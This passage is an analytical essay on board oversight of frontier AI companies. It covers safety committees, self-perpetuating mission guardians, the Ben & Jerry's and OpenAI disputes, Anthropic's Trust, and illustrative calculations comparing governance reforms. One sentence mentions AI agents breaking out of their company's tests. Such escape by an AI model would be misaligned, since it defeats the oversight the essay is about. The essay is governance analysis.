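A safety committee that does very little could be worse than none, because other people may become less careful. An engineer who would have objected to a risky launch, for example, might assume that the directors had checked it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that risk management can become "purely performative" unless independent groups check it regularly. A board committee would need such checks too.

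Directors may also be unable to judge what they are told. A director who does not understand a test of a model's ability to design viruses could approve a dangerous model after reading a reassuring summary, or block a harmless one because a result sounded alarming. Appointing auditors might not solve this, since internal audit teams may lack technical expertise too.

The most serious objection to board reform is that lawmakers may feel less need to regulate if they think boards are handling safety. According to VandeHei and Allen, Trump has no interest in new rules and has instead endorsed a framework in which AI companies regulate themselves.

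For example, suppose a board committee would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year and a law would prevent $300 million. If setting up the committee lowered the chance of the law passing by more than 33 percentage points, the public would be worse off. The committee could also raise that chance, because a company that already pays for audits has less reason to oppose a law that would make its competitors pay for them too.

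Fried and Reiter argue that strong safety directors at one or two companies would do little good, because other developers would rush to take up the profitable projects those companies turned down. This argument applies more to some dangers than others. For example, a cautious board can reduce the risk that its own company's agents break out of the company's tests, whatever its rivals do.

### Directors who do too much

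Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, focus mainly on what they call "self-appointed mission guardians," people who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' wishes. They know of only three companies that combine such guardians with investors whose interests may sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board in which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats. These directors chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine. They looked after Ben & Jerry's social mission, brand and charitable giving, while Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

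For about twenty years the two sides kept their disputes private. For instance, the directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and Unilever opposed their decision.

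In response to the decision, at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the license holder sued. Unilever settled with him in 2022 by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors' attempt to end sales in the territories had helped to make them permanent. Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

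Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble," because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which nearly destroyed the company but ended with Altman back in charge and most of the directors gone. Several safety-minded researchers later left, some to start competing companies.

Their explanation is about incentives. Ordinary directors have a fairly clear goal, profit, and investors can replace them if they fail. A company can't reward directors for reaching a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, and if those directors also choose their own successors, nobody else can easily correct a bad mistake. OpenAI's charter protects directors from liability when they put the mission first on safety matters.

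This argument does not apply to every company that a charity controls. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but both rely on the company's profits to pay for their work. Hershey's trust supports a school, so what benefits other shareholders usually benefits the school too. OpenAI's Foundation also gains from profits, but its mission may require it to turn down a lucrative project.

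In the original design of Anthropic's Trust, a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees and presumably remove them. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and expect the threat alone to discourage unreasonable decisions. They doubt investors would use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

### How strong is the Ben & Jerry's argument?

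Two crises are very little evidence. Ben & Jerry's had its board for 21 years before the dispute became public, and OpenAI had combined outside investors with a non-profit board for about four years before its crisis. Fried and Reiter accept that such arrangements may work for decades or even indefinitely, and say they don't know whether OpenAI's current guardians are good for society. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

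The financial damage is uncertain too. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results around then. An event study could not separate the effects of the two.

Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They may be right, but such directors can cause other crises. Boeing's shareholders elected its board, yet they and the passengers on its planes suffered badly. A fair comparison would count the harm that ordinary boards allow as well as the harm that guardians cause.

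Ben & Jerry's may also show what happens when directors have too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the company's structure exposed its mission to a parent company that nobody checked. The directors could make decisions about the brand, but Unilever could get around them by giving away the rights. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority, but their staff refused to accept their decision. In both cases the directors were willing to act but could not get their decision carried out. Making directors easier to remove would not have fixed this, though it might have deterred them from trying.

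Investors may use a kill switch to remove good trustees as well as bad ones. Suppose trustees block 20 releases, each of which would have earned investors $100 million. Ten would have been harmless, and the other ten would each have caused $1 billion of harm to outsiders. Investors reverse eight of the ten needless blocks but also two of the ten necessary ones. They gain $1 billion from the ten releases, and outsiders lose $2 billion. Even investors who judge correctly 80% of the time can make the public worse off, because they don't bear the full cost of their mistakes.

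The switch's usefulness also depends on who holds it. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic published its prospectus and expected investors to hold the switch. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees hold it instead. If so, the switch is less useful against bad management, although employees with money in the company would still have a reason to stop trustees from ruining the company.

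### Directors who do too little

The more common worry is that mission guardians will give in to pressure for profit. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* on "amoral drift," which argues that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about the mission, and that a drift toward profit may be inevitable. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a similar danger from investors. An AI company often needs more money, and each new group of profit-minded investors could shift the company's attention a little further from safety.

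OpenAI's history gives this worry some support. The company limited how much its investors could earn, but SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on removing the limit, and OpenAI removed it in 2025. OpenAI also changed its mission. In 2015, it described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return, and it dropped this phrase in 2019 when it began to take large investments.

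Guardians can also lack the votes to do much. Under the version of Anthropic's charter that Fried and Reiter examined, certain decisions could require the agreement of either 61% of the directors or a director elected by investors. The Trust's four directors out of seven make up only 57%, so they could have blocked those decisions but not made them alone. Refusing to release a model takes less power than changing the company's strategy, so this limit may have mattered less for safety than it seems.

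The best reply to the worry about drift is that someone outside the company can enforce the mission. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to reduce its non-profit to a shareholder without control. It abandoned the plan the next year after talks with the two attorneys general, who insisted that the non-profit stay in charge. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials will always have the will, means or political influence to do this. Few other people could try to enforce the mission, since directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the members of the public they are supposed to benefit.

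Investors need more power to remove guardians if the guardians do too much, and less if they do too little. Giving guardians a narrower job might help with both problems. For example, directors could have the power to delay a particular model for up to three months but have to publish their reasons later. A mistaken delay would do much less damage than a failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, and investors and the public would have a specific decision to judge.

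Writing the job down is not enough, though. Ben & Jerry's directors had a list of priorities, mostly on matters such as sustainability and charity, and the company's mission was supposed to be nonpartisan. Fried and Reiter think the dispute over Israel lay outside that mission. The directors disagreed, and the dispute went to court. A safety committee would probably need someone to decide quickly whether an issue was within its powers.

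### A rough calculation

Even without good data, a calculation can show what the case for reform depends on. Suppose an AI developer's models cause an expected loss of $1 billion a year, for example through a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A board reform costs $10 million a year and has a 30% chance of cutting the expected loss by a tenth, or $100 million. It also has some chance of raising the loss by the same amount, perhaps because directors learn less or staff become complacent.

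| | 10% chance of backfiring | 30% chance of backfiring |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reduction in losses | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected increase in losses | $10 million | $30 million |
| Cost of the reform | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result | $10 million gain | $10 million loss |

The reform is worth making only if its chance of backfiring is below 20%. Two reasonable people could estimate that chance at 15% and 25%, and so disagree about whether to go ahead. No study of boards is precise enough to settle their disagreement.

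Greater danger does not always make reform more attractive. If the expected loss were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the reform with a 10% chance of backfiring would gain $190 million, but the one with a 30% chance would still lose $10 million because its possible benefit and harm would grow equally. People who say the stakes are too high to wait for evidence still need a reason to think their reform is more likely to help than to hurt.

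A reform that would lose money on average can still be worth trying if the company can reverse it. Suppose the company could find out after one year whether the reform had worked, and drop it if it hadn't. With a 30% chance of backfiring, the reform would have an expected loss of $10 million in that first year. But it also has a 30% chance of working, which would bring a net gain of $90 million in each of the next four years, so the expected gain over five years is $98 million. If the company could never tell whether the reform had worked and kept it for all five years, it would expect to lose $50 million.

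Real companies would not learn this quickly, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whatever the board does. They could learn sooner whether directors received the test results they needed and whether managers changed any plans in response. A company that ran a trial without recording these things would spend money and learn very little.

### Comparing five reforms

To respond to a danger, a board has to learn of it in time, have the authority to act, be willing to act, and see its decision carried out. The table gives a judgment of how five reforms would affect each condition.

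| Reform | Learning of the danger | Authority | Willingness | Seeing it carried out | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More independent directors | Could get worse | No change | Probably better | No change | Easy, at the next election |
| Separate chair | Slightly better | No change | Perhaps better | No change | Easy, by a board vote |
| Safety committee with its own staff and a veto | Better | Better | Depends on its members | Better | Easy, unless it is in the charter or a legal agreement |
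| Direct reporting by safety staff and evaluators | Much better | No change | Slightly better | Better | Easy |
| Binding outside oversight | Better, if it can demand records | Better | Better | Better, if it can impose penalties | Hard, by design |

Improving the weakest condition usually does the most good. For example, a board might have a 30% chance of learning of a danger in time, a 90% chance of having the authority to act, a 60% chance of being willing to act, and an 80% chance of seeing its decision carried out. If these chances are unrelated, the board will prevent the harm about 13% of the time.

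| Change to the board | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| More independent directors raise willingness to 80% | 17% |
| The same, but the chief executive tells them less, so learning falls to 20% | 12% |
| Direct reporting raises learning to 60% | 26% |
| Direct reporting and more independent directors | 35% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why independent directors may be of little use without better information. On this reasoning, direct reporting is the easiest of the five reforms to justify without causal evidence. Safety staff could present their test results to directors with no executives in the room, and outside evaluators could send their reports to the board and managers on the same day. Staff could also tell directors whether a project had stopped after an order to halt it. Direct reporting would take few resources and would rarely cause delays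 by itself.

Direct reporting also has problems. Employees will not speak freely if they expect to lose their jobs for it, so the board would have to control any dismissal of the people who report to it. Directors could also receive so many warnings that they miss the important one. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* recommends using external auditors in addition to internal ones. That makes sense here, because insiders know where to look but have more to lose by complaining than outsiders do.

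A safety committee with its own staff and a veto addresses more of the conditions, but it could do more damage if it made bad decisions. Fried and Reiter note that safety questions arise in many AI projects, so a veto over safety could reach a large part of the business. A company could limit the veto to a few decisions, such as releasing a model that exceeds a set danger threshold. The staff might be the committee's most valuable feature, since directors with other jobs can hardly check test results themselves.

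Adding independent directors and separating the chair and CEO roles are inexpensive and easy to reverse, but they do little to fix the board's main weakness, its lack of information. For example, a chair can't put a safety report on the agenda if nobody has written one. These reforms make more sense as additions to direct reporting to the board than as a first step.

Easy reversal also lets managers or founders undo a useful reform just when it starts to get in their way. One compromise is to require six months' notice and a public explanation before a company reverses a reform. The company could still undo a mistaken reform, but not quickly enough to push through a particular risky launch.

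Binding outside oversight goes furthest in the other direction. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends independent bodies with funding that the company can't withdraw. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. By contrast, the trustees of Anthropic's Trust serve one-year terms, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. The proposed bodies would also publish reasons for their decisions, and some decisions would bind the company.

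They write from experience as members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. The board has issued more than 200 decisions, including binding orders to restore or remove posts. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% in whole or in part, by the board's own count. This shows that a company will accept some outside control. But the board may tend to recommend what Meta is likely to accept, and Meta loses far less by restoring a post than it would by holding back a new model.

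An outside body would also need access to unreleased models, and staff who could evaluate them within days. If it was slow or wrong, the protections that made it independent would also make it hard to fix. A company could reduce this risk by setting the body up for an initial three years, with funding guaranteed throughout and a public review before the end.
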